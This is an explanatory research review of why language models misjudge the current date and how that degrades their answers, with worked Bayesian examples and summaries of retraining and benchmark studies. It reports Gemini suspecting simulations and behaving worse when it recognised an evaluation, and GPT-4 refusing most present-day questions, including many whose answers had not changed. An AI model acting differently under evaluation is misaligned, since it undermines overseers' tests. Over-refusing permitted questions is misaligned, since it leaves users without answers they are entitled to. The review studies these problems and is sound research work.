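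Supplying the date does not always make a model give the right one. In the 2025 thread *Time craziness from the past*, one user put the date and time in Gemini 2.5's system instruction, but the model still gave a different date. Another user did the same and got the right date, and the model also correctly calculated that a 20-day experiment begun on 1 April had three days left after 17 April. The users may have used different settings or wording, and neither reported repeated trials.

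### A worked example of disbelief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how a model could see good evidence and still reject it. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements of Gemini. Suppose that a user claims it is late 2025 and shows the model what looks like a news article from that time. Such an article appears with probability 0.9 if the date is real and 0.01 if it is not. If the model's prior, its probability before it sees the article, is p, then afterward

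P(date is real) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

With a prior of 0.001 that the date is real, the posterior is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8 percent. With a prior of 0.5, it is about 99 percent. The article is equally strong evidence in both cases, since it is 90 times as likely to appear if the date is real than if it is false. The first model's posterior is low only because its prior was so low.

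More evidence should settle the matter if the sources are independent, meaning that one article being false would not make another more likely to be false. Each new article then multiplies the odds by 90. Starting from 1 to 999, the odds are 90 to 999 after one article and 8,100 to 999 after two.

The calculation changes if the model suspects that one person is inventing all the evidence. Suppose that, if the date is false, there is a 1 percent chance that such a person exists and would produce as many articles as the argument required. After the first article, a second is certain if the fabricator exists and has a probability of 0.9 if the date is real. The second article is now slightly more likely if the date is false, so it lowers the model's confidence that the date is real.

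| Articles shown | Independent sources | One suspected fabricator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 89.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 6.8% |

Karpathy's exchange fits the right-hand column. He supplied every article and image, so for a model that treated him as a possible deceiver, each new item added little evidence. He did not control the search tool. If a search result had the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, independently of anything he did, that single result would raise the probability from 6.8 percent to 87 percent.

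In Kaufman's examples, however, the model had search results and still suspected a simulation. A test designer could control the search tool as well as the user's messages and the date in the prompt. Once a model seriously considers that possibility, no amount of text can rule it out, because the designer could have fabricated all of it.

The prior of 0.001 is the least reasonable number in the example. A model that allowed for the usual lag between training and use would start with a substantial probability for late 2025. Even a prior of 5 percent would rise to 83 percent after one article, so a mild preference for 2024 cannot by itself make a model keep rejecting the date.

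A model can also reject evidence of the date because it overestimates how often users show it invented news. If it set that probability at 0.5 instead of 0.01, a single article would raise a prior of 50 percent to only 64 percent. Two models could therefore express the same doubt, one because it is too sure of the year and the other because it expects too much invented news.

### What the training experiments support

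Three explanations for Gemini's behaviour are plausible. The model may believe that today is the date when its knowledge ends, which would lower its prior for any later date. Training on artificial scenarios may have taught it that surprising material is usually part of an exercise. Or training against planted text may have made it suspicious of documents in general. The last two would raise the probability it gives to seeing such news when the date is false.

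Google DeepMind tested some of this by retraining Gemini 3 Flash from its pretrained version on responses written by different models. The team used the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data each time. The retrained model showed date confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when it was trained on the original responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Tests with responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave further evidence that it mattered which model wrote the responses.

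A belief that today's date is the training cutoff, if it comes from pretraining alone, is therefore not enough to make a model reject evidence of the date. All the retrained versions started with the same knowledge and cutoff, yet only some doubted that it was 2026. Fine-tuning could still create such a belief. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the years in OLMo 2's fine-tuning examples determined the year it stated, and Gemini 3 Flash may have learned an old year from Gemini's responses in a similar way.

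The next experiment supports this possibility. The team selected the 734 prompts where either Gemini's response or the original response mentioned a date, then treated them differently from the rest.

| The 734 prompts with dates | All other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Original responses | Present |
| Original responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Removed | Gemini's responses | Present |
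| Removed | Original responses | Absent |

Changing about 7 percent of the responses was enough to introduce or remove the behaviour, while removing the same prompts had almost no effect. The team thinks date confusion comes most strongly from the responses with dates, but fits the rest of Gemini's style so well that the model still shows it when those examples are removed. Developers trying to correct the problem should therefore add examples that handle recent dates properly, since deleting the bad ones may achieve little.

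The evidence for artificial scenarios as the cause is weaker. They are most common in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. But Google DeepMind found date confusion in a version of Gemini that had only been fine-tuned. The team's earlier study, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, compared fine-tuned-only and production versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two versions of each model behaved similarly on a range of safety tests, including how often they recognised an evaluation. The study does not list date confusion among its tests, so it supports only by analogy the idea that date confusion arises before reinforcement learning.

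The team also swapped the responses to 2,327 prompts where a model had mentioned that it might be in a simulation. Date confusion changed no more than expected from the number of responses swapped. The effect should have been unusually large if suspicion of simulations were the main cause. The behaviour could still have originated in reinforcement learning, if Gemini 3.1 Pro learned it that way and passed it on through its responses. The team considers this route possible for such behaviours in general.

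Models may reject evidence of the date because they have learned to distrust planted text, but this remains a conjecture. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of the model. A model that applied this training too broadly might call genuine articles fake, as Gemini did with Karpathy's. But such a model should also avoid relying on text it distrusts, and in Kaufman's examples Gemini planned to answer from the suspicious search results as if they described current reality. The retraining experiments did not isolate the effect of training against prompt injection. The nearest comparison swapped 210 responses in which a model had refused a request. This had no unusual effect on date confusion, but refusing a request is different from doubting a document.

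A model's suspicion that it is being tested deserves attention even when its answer is right. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it took the exercise as a test of its strategic ability. Their finding is not specific to dates, but if an unfamiliar year has the same effect, a model could take a real task less seriously simply because it received the task long after its training.

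### When doubt is reasonable

A model that accepted every date would also make mistakes. Novelists write about the future, developers test software with false clocks, and researchers supply wrong dates on purpose, as Jia did by shifting them 66 months. A user's document may also contain a typo. The text of a conversation doesn't prove what day it is, so some doubt is justified until the model can check.

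The danger of accepting evidence too readily is clearest in forecasting. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested forecasting systems that read news before making a prediction, and included one invented article among the passages. The models based their forecasts on the invented event. When they judged a passage in isolation, they could not tell invented news from real news after their cutoff, because neither was in their training data. Discarding every passage they flagged as fake would have removed at least a third of the real news.

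The models did better when they could compare passages. When told that exactly one of five was fabricated, they identified it in 94 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. They evidently noticed something odd about the fabricated passages, but could not reliably judge a passage on its own. Because they were told that there was exactly one fake, they did not have to estimate how common fakes are.

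A model can also have good reason to doubt a report from November 2026 and still accept that November 2026 has arrived, because an article with the right date can be false. When Gemini had no search tool, it could have told Karpathy that his date was plausible given the age of its training data, but that it could not confirm the headlines. If the date affects the task and the model can search, it should check the date against a source that the user did not supply. It can usually accept the date if the user only wants a document edited.

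## Errors in answers that depend on the date

A model that is wrong about the current year will still answer many questions correctly. If its answers are based on 2024 when the year is 2026, it will understate people's ages by about two years, because age is calculated from the current date. It will name the wrong finance minister only if the post has changed hands in the meantime, and it will almost certainly name the capital of France correctly.

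### How fast an answer goes out of date

For facts that change from time to time, the risk depends on how long they usually last. As an illustration, suppose that a post changes hands every five years on average, and that a change is equally likely at any moment. The chance that the last known holder is still in place t years later is

exp(−t/5)

This is 82 percent after one year and 67 percent after two. A model that assigned the name a probability of 100 percent at its cutoff and answers as if no time has passed is overconfident by 18 percentage points after one year and 33 after two. The table applies the same formula to other lifetimes, also for illustration.

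| Fact | Average lifetime | Still true after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version of a busy software package | 3 months | 14% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Holder of a post | 5 years | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| Something that changes once in 200 years | 200 years | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

For the 200-year fact, ignoring a year costs half a point, which nobody would notice.

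A model can make this correction without access to the current date. If the elapsed time is uncertain, as in the earlier example of estimating the date, the average chance that the holder is still in place is also 82 percent. But the model needs some idea of how long such facts last, and a constant rate is only a rough guide. An American president who took office in January 2025 will very probably still be in office a year later, and most of the risk of a change comes at the end of the term.

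### Office-holders

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues trained Google's T5 model on news articles from 2010 to 2018 without telling it when each was published. Asked about 2019, the model named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve, a post she had left in 2018. Asked about 2011, it named Theresa May as British prime minister, though she did not take office until 2016. Without dates, the model tended to name whoever had been in the news most.

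Later models do respond to a year in the prompt. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024), Herel, Bartek and colleagues put different dates before the sentences "Joe Biden is the US president" and "Donald Trump is the US president". The sentence to which Llama 3.2 3B assigned the higher probability changed roughly in line with the two men's terms. The model's training text ended in 2023, so it could only extrapolate for later dates.

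*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that heads of state are an easy case, with models scoring about 80 percent on them but 56 percent on companies and 26 percent on organisations. *Language Models Struggle to Achieve a Consistent Temporal Representation of Facts* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably models associate facts with the right dates. Its dataset, TimeStress, has 2,003 well-known facts that were true for a limited period, each paired with many right and wrong dates. The best models gave the answer a higher probability with a right date than with a wrong one in over 80 percent of comparisons, but no model got every comparison right for more than 6 percent of the facts.

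That standard is very strict, because an average fact has about 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones, which make more than 800 pairs, and a model can fail on the fact by misjudging just one. But some failures involved dates far outside the true period, which a model that knew the fact well should have found easy. TimeStress uses only periods that have ended, so the errors models make on it are unrelated to the training cutoff. They suggest that a model given the correct date may still pick the wrong name.

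### Ages and durations

*Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models did up to 35 percent worse when a question gave a relative time such as "3 years ago" instead of a year such as 2018, and suggests that the extra reasoning step causes the drop. A wrong assumption about the current date could also contribute, because a model must take the current year to be 2021 to read "3 years ago" as 2018.

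One task in EvolveBench rules out a mistaken belief about today's date as the cause of errors, because each question supplies everything the model needs to work out the relevant date. For example, a question states that George W. Bush was president on 11 July 2007 and asks who held the office 2,130 days later. That date is 10 May 2013, so the answer is Barack Obama. GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, answered 45 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 72 percent when the question gave the date. If recall was equally hard in both tasks, GPT-4o got the date close enough in roughly 62 percent of cases.

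If a model gets someone's age wrong, that is weak evidence that it has the current year wrong. A user who wants to know the cause can ask the model which year it took as the current one when calculating the age.

### The latest version of a program

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes six conversations in which people asked for code that used the latest version of a software library. In three, the model warned that its training had a cutoff but still made suggestions. In two others, the user seems to have had trouble with the code, and one of these users eventually traced the problem to an outdated version.

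A common error of this kind is calling a deprecated function, which a library's maintainers advise against using and may later remove. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found deprecated calls at rates of 25 to 38 percent across eight Python libraries. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), the same work found that the main cause was the age of the training data, but models used old functions even when newer versions offered safer ones.

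Some of these errors have causes other than a wrong date. An old function may have ten years of example code and its replacement only one, so a model may still favour the old function even though its training data covers both. Telling the model which version to write for does not fully solve the problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that leading models succeed only 48 to 51 percent of the time on GitChameleon 2.0, a test that specifies the version.

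### Superseded rules

An outdated rule can do more harm than a line of code that fails, because nothing alerts the user. *LLMLagBench* describes an indirect question put to Llama 3.1 70B about whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on American workplace standards with higher, less protective thresholds and expressed no doubt that its information was current. The EU had made 15 micrograms its biological limit in February 2024, two months after the model's published cutoff.

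Llama could not have learned the new limit from training text that ended in 2023, but it could have warned that such limits change. The correct answer also depended on location. An EU limit does not replace American law, so the model needed to ask where the factory was.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, measured the problem with 115 questions about German laws that changed after two models' cutoffs. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but from January 2025 an email was enough. Without search, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 percent. Neither model's legal reasoning earned full marks on any question.

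Many of these questions have only two possible outcomes, so random guesses on them would be right about half the time. A score of 40 percent is consistent with a model that keeps applying the old rule, since the researchers chose questions on which that rule gives the wrong result. The prompt also included an instruction to reply with a fixed refusal if the model had too little information. Sonnet 3.7 gave this refusal 22 times, and GPT-5.1 never gave it.

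The questions stated when the events took place, so the models did not have to work out the date. The models lacked information about the new law, and their answers gave no sign that one might exist. Prior and colleagues also cite a study by Vladika and colleagues in which eight models often gave outdated answers to medical questions after the evidence had changed.

### Searches that contain the wrong year

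A model that can search for missing facts may still put an outdated year in its query. In the forum thread *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), a user of the programming tool Cursor reported on 30 May 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to add "2024" to every search, as in "supabase cli macos homebrew 2024". Telling the model the date seemed to help. In another thread, *Cursor not aware about the date when thinking*, a user found the same year in a query written by Composer 1.5. A reply in a third thread, *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?*, attributes the problem to the models and recommends adding the date to the project's instructions.

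These reports cannot show how often models add a year such as 2024 to a search query, and someone looking for a 2024 release would want that year included. When the year is a mistake, it can be hard to notice, because a search for "best practices 2024" tends to return pages from 2024, which then seem to confirm the model's view of what is current. In tools that accept a date range, an end date in 2024 would exclude every newer page.

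EvolveBench gives some evidence of how old pages affect a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues asked models about the end of 2024 after showing them a paragraph about an earlier office-holder, employer or team. This lowered the scores of five models by 18 percent on average. Scores fell by 48 percent in the reverse test, where the question was about the past and the paragraph described the present. Dates in the text reduced the effect somewhat. When the researchers removed them in the second test, GPT-4o copied its answer from the paragraph on 40 percent of questions, up from 15 percent.

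### Was Obama still president "in December"?

Some wrong answers look like extreme errors about the date but probably have another cause. In the informal forum test mentioned earlier, models said that Obama was still president in December and that mammoths were still alive then. GPT-4.1 gave both answers and also said that Black people in Alabama were enslaved in June and that Adolf Hitler ruled Germany on 7 December. It usually gave these answers with a probability close to 100 percent.

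The model seems to pick a December that fits the period suggested by each question's wording. No single belief about today's date could produce all four answers, since the first would put the present between 2009 and 2017, the second thousands of years ago, and the third before 1865.

The Hitler answer supports this reading, because Pearl Harbor was attacked on 7 December 1941. Asked whether Nazis ruled Germany on that day of the year, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100 percent, but only 20 percent when the day was the 12th. A belief about the current year would not change with the day of the month. Gemini's reasoning about the mammoths supports the reading even more explicitly, because it interpreted the question as whether the species had ever lived through a December.

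A researcher could test whether a wrong date contributes to such answers by asking who was president "last December", which removes both the ambiguity and the hint in Obama's name. If the model still named Obama, a wrong belief about the present would be a serious possibility.

### Whether confidence falls along with accuracy

Every model becomes less accurate on events after its cutoff. That alone does not make it miscalibrated, because its confidence may fall too.

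In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5's accuracy on the harder financial facts fell from about 85 percent before the end of its measured knowledge to 33 percent afterward (the first figure is calculated from the paper's totals). It disclaimed knowledge of all the later facts, so its accuracy fell without overconfidence. Llama 3.3 70B was overconfident, since it claimed to know some of the later facts although its accuracy on them was close to guessing.

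Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent of *LLMLagBench*'s questions about news from after the last drop in its knowledge. It averaged 0.19 out of 2 on these questions. Since refusals score zero, its average on the questions it attempted was about 0.28, so most of those answers were wrong. Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined 13 percent and did worse, whereas the 27B version declined 46 percent.

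In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty more directly by asking six models for their confidence, as a percentage, in answers about scientific advances published after the models' cutoffs. They report expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. On multiple-choice questions about which method would lead to an advance, the error was 3 points for GPT-5.4, 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at least 20 for the other four. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, it ranged from 16 to 31 points, and all six models were overconfident.

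The cutoff probably explains little of that overconfidence. For the four models that could be compared before and after their cutoffs, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions differed by at most 5 points and was close to chance in both periods. Sonnet 4.5, which did well, may have read about some of the advances it was supposed to predict, because Wu and colleagues use its reliable cutoff of January 2025 and its training data ends six months later.

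Fine-tuning is another source of overconfidence that has nothing to do with dates. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than the base models they came from. To isolate the effect of the cutoff, a researcher would therefore have to compare the same model on equally difficult questions from both periods and calculate

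(confidence − accuracy) after the cutoff − (confidence − accuracy) before it

Suppose a model is 85 percent confident and 80 percent accurate before its cutoff, and 60 percent confident and 40 percent accurate after it. Its overconfidence is 15 points higher after the cutoff, having grown from 5 points to 20. The 40-point fall in accuracy would greatly overstate this increase, because the model's confidence also fell by 25 points.

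### Two early attempts at a correction

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already trying to make models' confidence depend on time. Dhingra and colleagues trained two T5 models on the same news articles, but for one of them they added a prefix such as "year: 2014" to each article. On questions about facts from 2019 and 2020, which were not covered in either model's training data, the dated model scored 22.2 out of 100 and the undated one 19.8. Neither model predicted any of the facts that had changed, and the dated model did better because it more often repeated facts that were still true.

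The model's confidence also changed more sensibly. As the year in the prefix advanced from 2019 to 2029, its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before than for those that had not. Among 86 handwritten questions, its uncertainty was higher for those about where a sports event would take place than for those about where a landmark would be. The experiment could not establish whether confidence fell by the right amount, because nobody in 2022 could check answers about 2029. Dhingra and colleagues add that their measure of uncertainty partly reflects how many answers a question could have.

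Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, could check the amount. They took systems trained on answers from 2018 and tested them on 322 questions with answers from 2021, about half of which had changed. A separate model estimated how long each fact would last, and they used its estimate to lower the system's confidence:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(fact lasts longer than the elapsed time)

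This is the same calculation as for the five-year post, except that the lifetime is learned rather than assumed. A system that was 90 percent sure of its answer about such a post would be 74 percent sure a year later.

The table gives the calibration error in percentage points for two systems. T5 answered from memory, and DPR looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Adjustment to confidence | T5 | DPR |
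|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 43.3 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 18.0 | 25.9 |
| Reduction based on predicted lifetime | 13.1 | 23.5 |
| Zero for every answer that really changed | 11.6 | 17.2 |

The predicted lifetimes cut the error by about half, but much of that gain, and most of it for DPR, came from lowering confidence in every answer. The adjustment hardly improved the systems' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and it did not correct any wrong answers.

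The method ignores how long a fact had already been true in 2018. This is harmless if facts change at a constant rate, but not for offices with fixed terms, where a president in the fourth year is much closer to leaving than one in the first. The method also requires the correct number of years elapsed, in this case three. A system that used 2018 as the current year would multiply its confidence by one and remain as overconfident as before.

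### Telling a wrong date from a missing fact

If a model names a former minister as the current one, it may have the wrong date, or it may never have learned of the successor. The direction of an error can help distinguish these causes. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) separates cases in which a model cites a newer law than it should from those in which it cites an older one. Missing knowledge of recent law can explain only the citation of older laws. But a wrong date could explain that too, so counting errors is not enough to identify the cause.

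An experiment could separate the causes by supplying the date and the facts independently. Suppose a minister's term ends on 31 May 2026, an announced successor takes over the next day, and a researcher asks a model that November who holds the post now. The researcher can give the model today's date, the schedule of terms, both or neither. The schedule must contain only information available before the handover, because a report of the new minister's first day would reveal that the date is 1 June or later.

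| Given to the model | If it only has the wrong date | If it only lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Former minister | Former minister |
| Today's date | Current minister | Former minister, ideally with less confidence |
| Schedule of terms | Former minister | Current minister |
| Both | Current minister | Current minister |

A model with both problems would need both pieces of information. If it still answered incorrectly after receiving them, the cause would be something else, such as poor reasoning or a strong tendency to give the old name.

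The experiment would need control questions about posts that had not changed hands, to show how many answers a date alters for no good reason. The researcher should also check that the model has adopted the date, for example by asking how long ago a known event took place, because van Adrichem and colleagues found that a prompt could change the year a model stated without changing its verb tenses. A further version could change only the date assigned to a source text, as *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) does with Wikipedia text.

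The German law questions already cover part of the design. They gave the date of the events, but the models still applied the old rules. When the software also supplied the law in force on that date, the share of correct outcomes rose to between 83 and 87 percent, so most of the errors came from missing facts.

### Warnings that nobody needs

A model that refuses every question about the present avoids giving outdated answers, but it also fails to give answers that are still correct. Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 their 322 questions, and it declined to answer 86 percent of them. It declined 95 percent of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and 79 percent of those whose answers had not.

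These percentages imply that nearly half of GPT-4's refusals were on questions whose answers had not changed. GPT-4 was still more likely to answer a question if its answer had not changed. Such questions made up about 51 percent of the total but roughly 81 percent of the few that GPT-4 answered. Zhang and Choi conclude that it abstained too often, which is probably right, but their labels may exaggerate the problem. An answer that stayed the same until 2021 could have changed by 2023, when they published the test, so GPT-4 had reason to be cautious.

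When a model makes the opposite error and denies knowing facts that it can recall, the user likewise cannot tell a useful warning from a routine one. The programming assistants that mentioned their cutoff and then suggested code did not identify which part might be out of date. A more useful reply would include a warning about the version number, which may have changed several times since training, but not about the language's basic syntax.

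### What search repairs

Language models struggle with some questions almost entirely because they lack facts that search can supply. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict when scientific advances would appear and scored its answers from 0 to 1. For events after the model's cutoff, searching older material raised the score by 0.07. Searching everything, including reports of the advances themselves, raised it by another 0.44.

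Search is less reliable when the correct answer has changed over time. Prior and colleagues compared ordinary web search with software that read the date in the question and retrieved only the laws in force on that day. The table gives the share of correct outcomes. The last two rows cover events that took place before an amendment, so the older law applied.

| Model and type of question | No search | Web search | Laws filtered by date |
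|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, law changed after cutoff | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after cutoff | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| GPT-5.2, older law applies | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law applies | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |

Web search helped both Claude models a great deal, but did little for GPT-5.1 and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's score. One likely reason is that the web mostly presents current law. On questions about older law, web search worked significantly better for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the filter from the better method. Even the right document may not be enough. *When LLMs Lag Behind* points out that in programming, a model can read the new documentation and still write the old code.

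The models in the web-search test also decided whether to search. A model that treats a law as unchanged has little reason to look it up, so it needs to predict which facts go out of date. Zhang and Choi based this decision on predictions of how long facts stay true. Their system consulted a 2021 copy of Wikipedia if the predicted chance that a fact had changed was at least 50 percent, and answered from memory otherwise. It looked up 46 percent of the questions and got 20.5 percent right, compared with 19.6 percent for a system that looked up all of them.
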